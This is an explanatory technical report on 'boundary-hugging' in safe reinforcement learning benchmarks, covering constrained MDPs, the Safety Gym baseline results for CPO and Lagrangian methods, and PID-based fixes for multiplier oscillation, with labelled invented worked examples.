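# How close safe reinforcement learning agents stay to their limits: boundary-hugging in Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe results

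## What the benchmarks ask of an agent, and why the best answer usually lies on the limit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions, often by giving each possible action a probability. An episode is one run of the task, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that run. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

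In safe reinforcement learning, the environment returns a cost as well as a reward. The agent incurs cost whenever something unsafe happens, such as a robot rolling into a forbidden area, and the designer sets a limit on the average cost per episode. The agent should earn as much reward as it can within that limit. Since 2019, three linked projects, Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe, have given researchers common tasks and published scores for this problem. In those scores, agents often finish training at or very near a limit instead of well inside it, a pattern this report calls boundary-hugging. Much of this pattern follows from how the problem is defined, regardless of the training algorithm.

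### Cost as a separate number

One alternative to a limit is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each unsafe event. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the oldest of the three projects, illustrates the problem with this using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets the fine before training and the trips pay well enough, the policy that earns the most may be to drive recklessly and pay the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the agent meets it.

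Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper behind Safety Gym, that a designer cannot know in advance which penalty will produce which level of safety. A penalty set too low produces an unsafe agent, and one set too high may keep the agent from learning anything. A fixed penalty also doesn't require the agent to behave safely during training, even if the final policy is safe.

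The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected episode cost (the sum of the costs in one episode), and d for the cost limit. The problem is then:

maximize R(π) over all policies π with C(π) ≤ d

A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, though Ray and colleagues combine them into one. The default is still to limit the average cost over all episodes, but researchers have also set stricter limits on the probability of a very costly episode, the average cost over the worst episodes, and the expected cost in each state.

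A policy gains nothing in this problem by keeping its average cost below d rather than at d. Policies with average costs of 24 and 0 are equally admissible, and return alone decides between them. Ray and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which reducing cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense, and that the limit marks that point.

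That defence works only if somebody chose the limit, d, because harm stops mattering there. The environments in Safety Gym define costs but set no limit. The Safety Gym paper leaves d to the human designer, as a setting of the algorithm, and uses 25 in all its own experiments. Later work has mostly kept that number. Harm probably doesn't stop mattering at 25 steps inside a danger zone, so it seems fairer to treat the figure as a convention that makes scores comparable.

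Although the constraint treats all costs within the limit alike, the paper's rule for ranking trained agents gives some credit for lower cost. Any agent that breaks the limit ranks below every agent that keeps it. Among agents that keep it, a higher return counts as better, and so does a lower cost rate, which is the total cost over the whole training run divided by the number of steps.

### Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

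OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. Each environment puts one of three robots in a cluttered arena simulated with the MuJoCo physics engine. Point turns and drives on a flat plane, Car has two wheels with separate motors, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls in each. The robot's task is to reach a series of goal positions (Goal), press a series of highlighted buttons (Button), or push a box to a series of positions (Push).

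The unsafe elements include hazards, which are circles on the floor that a robot can drive across, incurring a cost. Vases are fragile blocks, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects. In the Button tasks, pressing the wrong button is also unsafe. Level 0 of each task has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. Three robots, three tasks and three levels make 27 environments, of which 18 have constraints. Each name combines the robot, task and level, as in PointGoal1. The software randomizes the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorize one safe path.

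*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents Peking University's successor to Safety Gym, built partly because the original depended on linking software that lost support after 2021. The new suite keeps the three robots and three tasks, and adds two robots (Racecar and Ant) as well as camera-only and multi-agent problems. Its most useful addition for studying boundary-hugging is a family of velocity tasks, in which a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward by running and incurs cost by running too fast. The developers also retuned the Point and Car models to stop them oscillating, so PointGoal1 scores from 2019 and from Safety-Gymnasium come from slightly different robots, and small differences between the scores mean little.

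OmniSafe is a library of training algorithms from much the same Peking University group. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) explain in *OmniSafe* that OpenAI's 2019 code covered four algorithms, had not been updated since its release, and relied on an obsolete version of TensorFlow. OmniSafe groups dozens of algorithms into families. Primal-dual methods update the policy and the weight on cost in turn. A second group, which includes Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), treats each policy update as a small constrained optimization problem. Penalty-based methods add a fixed-form penalty for exceeding the limit, and some other algorithms change the decision problem itself, for example by ending an episode early.

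*On-Policy Algorithms*, part of OmniSafe's documentation, has a table of average reward and average cost for 20 algorithms, 16 of them constrained, on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On-policy algorithms learn only from data that the current policy has just produced. Eight of the tasks are navigation tasks with the Point and Car robots, and six are velocity tasks. The cost limit is 25 for all of them.

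### What a limit of 25 means

By default, these environments use an indicator cost, which is 1 on a step when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise, however near the agent came. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends the same restriction because the designer then only has to say which event counts, not how much worse a deep intrusion is than a shallow one. The sum over an episode is the number of unsafe steps.

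Each episode in the 2019 experiments lasted 1,000 steps, so an average episode cost of 25 means the agent is unsafe on 2.5% of steps, an average cost of 0.025 per step. The episode cost doesn't depend on how the unsafe steps are grouped, so a robot that stays in one hazard for 25 steps has the same cost as one that clips 25 hazards for one step each.

The two generations of benchmark count costs slightly differently. In Ray and colleagues' protocol, the cost of a step is at most 1, however many unsafe things happen on it, so an episode's total cost cannot exceed 1,000. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes the cost of a step in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks as the sum of the task's active yes-or-no channels. Safety-Gymnasium's code documentation says that, by default, every cost is 1 or 0 on a given step. The two descriptions agree if this setting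 applies to each channel separately, which is the more likely reading.

The effect on the limit depends on the task. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, level 1 has eight hazards and one vase, and only the hazards carry a cost, so the old and new conventions give the same number. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and the page lists contact and velocity constraints for the vases on top of the hazard cost. A robot that knocks a vase while standing in a hazard would incur a cost of 1 under the 2019 protocol and at least 2 under the summed version. A limit of 25 is therefore somewhat tighter on level 2 in Safety-Gymnasium than it was in Safety Gym, but it is unclear by how much, because average totals do not show how often two unsafe events coincide.

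Ji, Zhang and colleagues define expected cost with discounting, which gives later steps less weight, whereas the figure of 25 refers to the undiscounted total. Tetteh and Fleming note that the implementations they used train on discounted estimates but report undiscounted sums. A steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps without discounting, but to only about 2.5 with a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step.

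### Why the optimum lies on the limit

A limit changes the best policy only if incurring cost brings in reward. In the Goal task it does, by way of time. The task pays the robot at every step for the distance it has closed:

r = (D_last − D_now) × β

where D_last and D_now are the distances to the goal one step ago and now, and β is a scaling constant. Over one trip to a goal these payments telescope. The terms in the middle cancel, and the robot collects β times the distance it started from, less whatever remains, along any path at all. A detour round a hazard therefore loses nothing on the trip itself. What it uses up is steps, of which there are 1,000. Each goal reached pays a bonus and brings up a new goal with new distance to close, so a robot that cuts across hazards completes more trips and earns more in total.

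Suppose policy A has an average cost below the limit, C(A) < d, and policy B has a higher average return but an average cost above d. A third policy could choose between them at random before each episode, running B with a small probability p and A otherwise. Its average cost is (1 − p)C(A) + pC(B), which stays within d if p is small enough. Its average return is (1 − p)R(A) + pR(B), which is higher than R(A), so A is not optimal. The same argument applies to any policy with an average cost below the limit if another policy has a higher return, so such a policy can be optimal only if it would also be optimal with no limit.

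Optimization theory packs the same conclusion into the Lagrangian, a single objective that charges a price λ for each unit of cost:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The price λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The constrained problem becomes a search for the policy that makes L as large as possible while λ makes it as small as possible, and many of the benchmark algorithms carry out that search by adjusting the two in turn. When the problem has such a solution, with policy π* and multiplier λ*, the policy maximizes L at that price and three conditions hold: C(π*) ≤ d, λ* ≥ 0, and

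λ*(C(π*) − d) = 0

The last condition is called complementary slackness. Because the product is zero, at least one of its factors must be zero. If λ* is positive, the expected cost therefore equals d exactly. If the expected cost is below d, then λ* is zero, the cost term drops out of L, and π* maximizes return alone. The limit is said to "bind" when λ* is positive and to be "slack" when λ* is zero. Raising d by one unit raises the best attainable return by about λ*.

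A rough test of whether a limit binds on a task is to train an agent without the constraint and see whether its cost exceeds the limit. In the OmniSafe table, the four unconstrained algorithms have average costs between about 46 (on PointGoal1) and 960 (on the humanoid velocity task), and none averages below the limit of 25 on any task. This suggests that the limit binds on all 14 tasks, but doesn't prove it, because a trained unconstrained agent may not match the best unconstrained policy, and some costs vary widely around their averages. Plain policy gradient, for example, has an average cost of 57 on CarGoal1, with a standard deviation of 48.

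The theory describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. Neural networks can represent only some of the possible policies, and Tetteh and Fleming point out that with such networks the Lagrangian does not guarantee even that the average cost stays within the limit. A robot that barely moves also scores a very low cost, because it rarely touches a hazard. An average cost of 8 on a task where the limit should bind could therefore come from a careful agent that gives up some return or from one that never learned the task. Only the reward column can help to tell them apart.

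If the best policy usually lies on the limit, an agent's average cost should rise or fall with that limit. *AutoCost* (2023) provides a small piece of evidence for this from Safety Gym. With a limit of 0.5, a fiftieth of the usual limit, two constrained algorithms brought their average cost down to 0.5. With a limit of 0, however, both failed to reach zero violations.

### An invented example with two routes

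In a made-up example, a robot can take one of two routes in each episode. The detour avoids every hazard and earns a return of 15 at a cost of 0. The straight route earns 27 at a cost of 60. If the cost limit is 25, a robot that always goes straight exceeds it, while one that always takes the detour uses none of the allowed cost.

The best policy mixes the two routes. Going straight in a fraction p of episodes costs 60p on average, and 60p = 25 gives p = 0.417. The average return is then 15 + 12 × 0.417 = 20. The multiplier is the extra return divided by the extra cost, 12/60 = 0.2. With that multiplier, the straight route's penalized return is 27 − 0.2 × 60 = 15, the same as the detour's, so the multiplier alone gives no reason to prefer either. At 0.19 the best choice is to go straight every time, with an average cost of 60, while at 0.21 it is to take the detour every time, with a cost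 of 0. This abrupt switch causes problems for any algorithm that has to find the multiplier by trial and error.

The same calculation for other limits:

| Cost limit d | Share of episodes on the straight route | Average cost | Average return | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7% | 10 | 17 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 41.7% | 25 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 83.3% | 50 | 25 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100% | 60 | 27 | 0 |

Average cost matches the limit until the limit passes 60. Above 60, the robot behaves as it would with no limit, so raising the limit further adds no reward, and the best policy's average cost stays below the limit.

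A real agent can get this effect without choosing at random, because Safety Gym shuffles the arena before every episode. A deterministic policy can cut across the hazards on layouts where that gains the most reward and go round them on the others, so averaging over layouts replaces the random choice.

The robot's average cost is exactly at the limit of 25, but none of its episodes comes close to that figure. In 58.3% of them it incurs no cost, and in the other 41.7% it incurs 60, which is 2.4 times the limit. A robot that incurred exactly 25 every time would have the same average and satisfy the same constraint, and the Lagrangian would penalize both equally. Tetteh and Fleming give a starker example, in which a policy has 90 episodes with no cost and 10 with a cost of 100 each. Its average of 10 is comfortably within the limit, yet one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. If the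 designer instead required every episode to stay within 25, the robot in the two-route example would have to take the detour each time, and its return would drop from 20 to 15.

### The cost limit and the hazard edge

In these benchmarks, "close to the limit" can mean close to the cost limit or close to the edge of a hazard. The cost limit is the maximum allowed average cost per episode, such as 25. The hazard edge is the line in the arena where the cost jumps from 0 to 1. In the velocity tasks, a speed limit takes the place of the edge. Skirting, the spatial form of boundary-hugging, means moving along the edge of a hazard or just under the speed limit without incurring any cost.

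The shortest path around a circular hazard runs along its rim. A wider path takes more steps and doesn't lower an indicator cost, which is 0 whether the robot is a centimetre outside the hazard or on the far side of the arena. The robot's simulated lidar, a ring of distance sensors, gives readings that rise smoothly as an object gets closer, so the robot has the information it needs to keep a margin, but neither the reward nor the cost gives it an incentive to do so.

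An agent can stay close to the cost limit without staying close to the edge of any hazard. The robot in the two-route example could easily do this, averaging a cost of 25 by driving through the middle of hazards in some episodes. An agent can also stay close to hazard edges while remaining far below the cost limit. A robot that narrowly misses every hazard has an episode cost of 0, the lowest possible, but a brief burst of motor noise would push it into one. A third robot might skirt every hazard and occasionally clip a corner, for 25 steps in all, and so be close to both boundaries. It would look the same in a table of results as the robot that drives through the middle. An average cost doesn't show where each robot went, so telling the two apart requires a record of their paths.

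## The 2019 Safety Gym baselines: Lagrangian methods at the limit, CPO above it

The oldest scores on these benchmarks are average episode costs, so they measure how close agents stayed to the cost limit, not how close they came to the edges of hazards. Two methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier finished training with costs close to the limit of 25. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which had beaten a method of that kind two years earlier, finished above the limit on nearly every task.

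Ray and colleagues trained CPO and four other algorithms on all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, with three random seeds (repeat runs that differ only in their random numbers) for each. Two of the four, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), ignore cost. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO is a simpler related method that, in this version, stops an update early when the policy has moved too far. The other two, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, add to these methods a multiplier λ that rises while the average cost is above 25 and falls while it is below.

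The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, and the four-legged Doggo trained for 100 million steps in batches of 60,000. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, so a Point agent trained on 10,000 episodes in about 333 batches, with 30 episodes for each policy update.

### How CPO chooses an update

Joshua Achiam, who co-wrote the Safety Gym study with two others, had also led the work on CPO. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) aimed to keep every policy within the limit during training, not just the last one. But nobody knows a new policy's cost until it has run.

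CPO predicts a new policy's cost from episodes the current policy has just produced. For each action in those episodes, it estimates the advantage, meaning how much more reward or cost followed than the current policy would normally get from the same state. A new policy that makes high-cost actions more likely gets a higher predicted cost. CPO assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the current one, which is nearly right if the two are similar.

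Solving even this problem exactly takes too much computation for a large neural network, so CPO replaces the predicted return and cost with straight-line approximations. Write x for the change in the policy's parameters. CPO then looks for the x that will

maximize gᵀx, subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of return and cost, which show how much each changes when the parameters change slightly. The number c is the current policy's cost minus the limit, so it is negative when the cost is below the limit. The last condition defines the trust region, the set of steps small enough for the approximations to be reliable. H measures how strongly a parameter change alters the policy's action probabilities, and δ limits the total alteration.

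If the policy is so far below the limit that no step in the trust region could reach it, the cost condition drops out and CPO takes the best step for reward. Once a step could reach the limit, CPO moves in the direction H⁻¹(g − λb), where λ is the weight on cost that keeps the predicted cost at or below the limit. CPO computes λ from scratch at each update, whereas a primal-dual method adjusts the previous value. Nothing in this procedure keeps the policy away from the limit, so if a CPO agent still has reward to gain, its predicted cost should rise to the limit and stay there.

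Sometimes a bad update leaves the policy so far over the limit that no step in the trust region has a predicted cost within it. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that cuts cost:

x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b

CPO ends every update with a line search. It checks the proposed step against the sampled episodes, without the straight-line approximation, and shortens the step until the estimated cost and the change in the policy are acceptable.

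The method's guarantee is loose. Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of the prediction problem can exceed the limit by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest magnitude, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With their settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the bound is about 5,600 times ε. An ε of 0.001 would therefore permit an overshoot of 5.6, on tasks whose limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. Actual overshoots can be far smaller than this worst case.

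The 2017 version of CPO therefore included a safety factor called cost shaping. On most tasks, a second neural network estimated the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and CPO limited the sum of this estimate and the true cost. On the two simplest tasks, CPO's cost settled almost exactly on the limit. A primal-dual method with the same kind of policy update often overcorrected or undercorrected. Even without cost shaping, CPO nearly kept to the limit.

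### Scores at the end of training

Two years later the order was reversed. OpenAI described the Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO, overturning a previous result in the field".

To average over tasks with very different scales, Ray and colleagues divided each algorithm's final scores by those of unconstrained PPO in the same environment. Their measure of violation, leaving out a guard against division by zero, is

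violation = max(0, C − 25) / (C_PPO − 25)

where C is the agent's average episode cost and C_PPO is that of unconstrained PPO. A violation of 0 means an average cost at or below the limit, and a violation of 1 means an excess as large as PPO's. The averages over all 18 environments were:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
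| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The same violation score can mean very different numbers of unsafe steps on an easy course and a crowded one. In an environment where PPO has an average cost of 60, it exceeds the limit of 25 by 35. A score of 0.02, about what the Lagrangian methods got, then means an average cost 0.7 above the limit, or 25.7. CPO's score of 0.593 means about 46. Where PPO's average cost is 200, the same two scores mean about 28.5 and 129.

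The learning curves help show whether the Lagrangian agents finished at the limit or far below it, which the violation score cannot. The study plots average episode cost against training steps, with a dashed red line at the limit of 25. The curves for the Lagrangian methods end around the line, while CPO's stay above it in almost every environment. The unconstrained agents' costs go much higher, on axes that reach 80 for PointGoal1 and 300 for some Button tasks. The cost axis starts above zero on five of the six Point tasks, so no algorithm's average cost fell to zero at any stage of training on those tasks.

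The small remaining violations are also consistent with agents that finished on the limit, because runs scattered evenly around the limit always produce a violation a little above zero. Suppose six runs end with costs of 22, 23, 24, 26, 27 and 28. Their mean is exactly 25, but the formula includes only the three excesses, so the average excess is 1. With PPO's cost at 60, that is a violation of 0.029, slightly more than either Lagrangian method scored.

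Splitting the results by robot changes what the averages seem to say:

| Algorithm | Point: return, violation | Car: return, violation | Doggo: return, violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348, 0.054 | 0.373, 0.004 | 0.0, 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565, 0.014 | 0.374, 0.022 | 0.054, 0.019 |
| CPO | 1.005, 0.353 | 0.794, 0.361 | 0.552, 1.065 |

Much of CPO's high average violation comes from Doggo, where its violation was larger than PPO's. On the wheeled Car and the simple Point, it was about 0.36. CPO did reduce violations compared with TRPO, the algorithm it is based on. On the Point tasks, TRPO had a return of 1.436 and a violation of 0.975. CPO's violation was lower by well over half, and its return was about 30% lower.

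The Lagrangian methods' excellent scores on Doggo are weak evidence that they keep to the limit, because their agents barely learned the task. PPO-Lagrangian earned no return there and TRPO-Lagrangian almost none, although unconstrained PPO and TRPO learned to control the same robot. Doggo supplies a third of this evidence. The Point and Car results are better evidence, because those agents earned a substantial share of the unconstrained return.

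### Why CPO overshot

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO, and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks on which earlier work had tested CPO. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) explains that the experiments indicated CPO was correctly limiting the predicted cost, so he surmises that the fault lay in the gap between predicted and actual cost.

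Such a gap can have several causes. OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, a guide to a later algorithm built to improve on CPO, lists errors from sampling a limited number of episodes, from the straight-line and quadratic approximations, and from the conjugate gradient method. CPO uses that method because inverting H exactly would take too long.

The published settings suggest that sampling error was much larger in 2019 than in 2017. In the two 2017 tasks where CPO's cost settled almost exactly on the limit, episodes lasted 15 to 65 steps and a batch held 50,000 steps, so each update used at least 750 episodes. A Point or Car update in Safety Gym used 30, each with a different layout. If a robot's cost is 0 in some episodes and 60 in others, as in the two-route example, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5. A batch could easily average 20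 or 30 when the true mean is 25. Sampling error can't be the whole explanation, though, because Doggo had the worst violations despite using 60 episodes per update.

Random errors should also leave cost below the limit about as often as above it, so CPO's lasting excess requires errors biased towards underestimating cost. One plausible source is the optimization itself. It selects steps with high predicted reward and acceptable predicted cost, which favours steps whose cost estimates happen to be too low in the sample.

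A hypothetical example shows how such a bias could keep an agent above the limit. Suppose each update produces a policy whose cost is 10 higher than predicted, and the current policy's cost is 35. CPO finds a step predicted to reduce the cost by 10, but the error cancels the reduction and the cost stays at 35. The next update starts from scratch and ends the same way. A Lagrangian method would keep raising λ while the measured cost stayed above the limit of 25, until the penalty outweighed the error. This would explain why the Lagrangian methods stayed close to the limit despite their own approximation errors, but the 2019 experiments did not isolate the mechanism.

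Two other differences between the studies weaken the comparison. The 2019 version of CPO left out cost shaping, which had served as its safety factor. That probably explains only part of the excess, given how well the unshaped version had done in 2017. The 2019 team also tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warned against treating the results as the best these algorithms could do. OmniSafe later reimplemented CPO, so the 2019 scores reflect one implementation as well as the method.

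### Scoring 25 and 0 alike

The violation measure cannot go below zero, so an agent with an average cost of 25 scores the same as one with an average of 0. The measure therefore gives researchers no reason to prefer an algorithm that leaves a margin.

The justification is again that safety saturates at the limit. Achiam bases his case for constraints on established safety engineering, where a requirement is a condition that a system must meet for its engineers to regard a risk as controlled. A benchmark that gave credit for every unit of cost below the limit would need an exchange rate between cost and reward, and constraints are supposed to remove the need to choose one. Such a benchmark would also rank overly cautious robots above useful ones that already met the requirement.

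Whether 25 unsafe steps can be a saturation point depends on the harm. Suppose a motor can run hot for 25 seconds of each 1,000-second run without damage and cools fully between runs. Ten hot seconds are then no better than 25, as the argument requires. But this limit applies to each run, and a motor that runs hot for 60 seconds in five runs out of twelve, and stays cool in the rest, burns out even though it also averages 25. If harm saturates within an episode, the designer should limit every episode rather than the average.

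An average limit suits harm that accumulates across many episodes. For example, a warehouse might have 100 robots and a repair crew that can fix 2,500 scuffed boxes a day. If each robot runs one episode a day, the crew can keep up as long as the robots average no more than 25 scuffs each, even if some cause more than others. Reducing scuffs below that average would bring the warehouse little benefit. This reasoning doesn't apply to robots striking people, because the tenth blow is no more acceptable than the first.

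Achiam also raises the possibility that the limit is set at a safe distance from a catastrophe that must never happen. An agent could then safely stay at the limit but could never exceed it, even during training, so a low violation score at the end of training would not be enough.

It is unclear from Safety Gym which of these readings applies to its hazards. Achiam calls them crude representations of hazards in robotics, and says the benchmark is useful for judging learning procedures but not systems meant for deployment. In later experiments in his thesis, the limit is 50 for Car and 200 for Doggo, a legged robot, on the same level of the Button task. There is no obvious reason why four times the exposure to wrong buttons or hazards should be harmless for a legged robot, so the limits more likely reflect what each robot could learn to do.

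### Cost over the whole of training

The study's other safety measure, the cost rate over all of training, does distinguish between costs of 25 and 0. Normalized to PPO's rate, it shows that the Lagrangian methods incurred about a quarter as much cost during training as PPO did, and CPO about two-thirds as much.

The ranking of TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian depends on which environments are included. Over all 18 environments, TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate, so the study's ranking rule places neither above the other. On the Point tasks alone, TRPO-Lagrangian had both the higher return and the lower cost rate.

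Ray and colleagues argue for counting all costs, not only those above the limit, because equal sums of cost typically carry equal safety risk. If so, going from 25 to 0 removes as much risk as going from 50 to 25, but the violation measure ignores the first reduction because the limit is 25. One could reconcile the two by using the limit as a pass mark and the cost rate to choose among agents that pass, which is roughly how the ranking rule works. Cost below the limit would then still matter.

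The study acknowledges two weaknesses in the cost rate. A much longer run can dilute the harm done early in training, and the rate cannot distinguish a steady cost from one that swings widely, although the study treats the swinging run as clearly worse. For example, a run that holds its average cost at 25 throughout and a run that spends half its episodes near 0 and half near 50 both have a cost rate of 0.025. If training happens to stop while the second run is near 0, its violation is also zero, and the two runs score the same on safety.

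## Multiplier oscillation and the PID fix

In Lagrangian training, cost can easily swing between too high and too low because the rule that adjusts the multiplier λ reacts late. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found that under the standard rule, cost oscillated, or overshot the limit and settled slowly, in most Safety Gym environments. They replaced that rule with a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a feedback rule that engineers use to hold a quantity such as a furnace's temperature at a chosen value. The controller damped the swings but still targeted the cost limit.

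### Why the multiplier lags behind cost

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page of the library's documentation, gives the standard update for TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. In slightly simplified notation it is:

λ_next = max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the average episode cost in the latest round of training, d is the cost limit and η is a step size. The max keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for incurring cost.

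As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all excesses C − d so far. Control engineers call this integral control because the output depends on the accumulated error.

Suppose cost oscillates around the limit d like a sine wave. The multiplier λ rises whenever cost is above d, even while cost is falling, so it peaks when cost returns to d, a quarter of a cycle after cost peaked. Because the penalty is heaviest at that point, cost keeps falling below the limit. λ then shrinks while cost is below d, and is lowest when cost rises back through d. Stooke and colleagues found this quarter-cycle lag in their own training curves and describe it as characteristic of badly tuned integral controllers.

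The accumulated sum also determines the average cost over a run. If λ never touches zero, the average excess over N rounds is exactly

(λ_end − λ_start) / (ηN)

If the multiplier λ stays within some range, the average cost approaches the limit d as the run gets longer, however widely the cost swings. The long-run average can stay clearly below the limit only if λ is sometimes zero. This fits the 2019 learning curves, in which the Lagrangian agents' costs ended around the limit.

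OmniSafe warns that a large step size η, or a large starting λ, can leave the agent with little reward, while small values can let it violate the constraint. Small values can do this because λ rises only as excess cost accumulates. To go from λ = 0 to λ = 1, a run must accumulate at least 1/η units of excess cost, which is 10 units when η is 0.1 but 1,000 when η is 0.001.

### An invented example of the swing

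Let e be the average cost minus 25. In each round, λ rises by 0.05e, and then e changes by 4 − 4λ. The 4 is the increase in cost as the agent learns to earn more reward, and the 4λ is the reduction due to the penalty. The two cancel when λ = 1.

Cost starts at 30 and λ at 1. Over the next six rounds, cost falls to 29, 27.2, 25.0, 22.7, 21.0 and 20.0. λ climbs to 1.56 in the first three rounds and peaks just as cost reaches the limit of 25, so the penalty is then 56% heavier than necessary. λ doesn't drop back below 1 until round 7, after cost has bottomed out at 5 below the limit. Cost is back at 30 in round 13. The cycle takes about 14 rounds and the swings never shrink, although cost averages 25.0 over the cycle.

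If training stopped at round 6, the agent would finish 5 below the limit. At round 13 it would finish 5 above.

### Damping the oscillator

The swing has a standard description in physics. Stooke and colleagues take it from Platt and Barr, who analysed a neural system for constrained optimization in 1988. Let x be the parameters being learned, f(x) the quantity to minimize (here, minus the return) and g(x) the excess C − d. A dot means the rate of change over training, and α is the learning rate of the multiplier. Gradient learning then follows

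ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = αg

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second into it gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The term αg∇g pulls the parameters back towards g = 0, where the cost equals the limit, and Aẋ acts as friction. Platt and Barr showed that the system settles on a solution that meets the constraint if A is positive definite, which means friction acts in every direction. They also noted that it tends to oscillate before settling, with a frequency and settling time that depend on α. The example oscillates forever because it has no friction.

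Stooke and colleagues add friction by letting λ respond to the current excess as well as the accumulated one. In the equation for λ̇, this proportional term appears as βġ, where β sets its strength:

λ̇ = αg + βġ

ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + αg∇g = 0

The extra matrix β∇g∇gᵀ acts along the direction in which cost changes fastest, and it can never make the damping negative. The older quadratic penalty method has a similar effect but also adds a second matrix that may reduce the damping.

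The proportional term doesn't move the resting point. At rest, g is zero and constant, so ġ is also zero and the term vanishes. Stooke and colleagues give this as the reason Platt and Barr's results still hold.

In the example, suppose the penalty in each round is the accumulated λ plus 0.1e. The two versions then run as follows:

| Round | Penalty, accumulated only | Cost | Penalty, with 0.1e added | Cost |
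|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 30.0 | 1.00 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 29.0 | 1.75 | 27.0 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 27.2 | 1.55 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 25.0 | 1.32 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 22.7 | 1.12 | 23.0 |
| 6 | 1.24 | 20.0 | 0.89 | 23.6 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 25.1 | 0.94 | 25.2 |
| 13 | 0.77 | 30.0 | 1.02 | 25.2 |

With the added term, the penalty jumps at once and is falling by round 2, while the accumulated-only penalty is still climbing. The swing shrinks by about 22.5% a round. Both versions oscillate around a cost of exactly 25, because the accumulated part of λ stops changing only at that cost.

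The penalty still needs the integral term, which accumulates past violations. If the penalty were only 0.1e, it would reach the balancing value of 1 only when e was 10, so cost would settle at 35, which is 10 above the limit. Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term because some violation would otherwise remain at the end of training.

Stooke and colleagues call the cost threshold, d, "a setpoint which the system should maintain". The controller therefore aims to keep cost at d rather than below it, just as a thermostat set to 25 degrees keeps a room at 25 degrees. A designer who wants a margin has to lower d, although Stooke and colleagues mention that a limit may already include one. The controller also does not steer a robot away from the edges of hazards, because it measures only average episode cost.

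### The PID rule line by line

The full algorithm has three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, which the designer chooses. Writing (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, it works like this:

1. Before training, set the accumulated error I and the previous cost to 0.
2. In each round, measure the average episode cost C.
3. Compute the current error, Δ = C − d.
4. Compute the recent rise in cost, ∂ = (C − C_previous)₊. A fall counts as 0, so this term resists increases in cost but never slows a decrease.
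5. Update the accumulated error, I = (I + Δ)₊.
6. Set λ = (K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)₊.
7. Store C as the previous cost and use λ in the next policy update.

With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the traditional Lagrangian method.

For example, take a limit of 25 and gains of K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.05 and K_D = 0.1. Suppose I is 20 and cost has just risen from 28 to 31. Then Δ is 6, ∂ is 3 and I becomes 26, so λ = 0.6 + 1.3 + 0.3 = 2.2. If cost falls to 27 in the next round, Δ is 2, ∂ is 0 and I becomes 28, so λ = 0.2 + 1.4 = 1.6. The penalty falls by more than a quarter while cost is still above the limit. With the integral term alone, it would have risen from 1.3 to 1.4.

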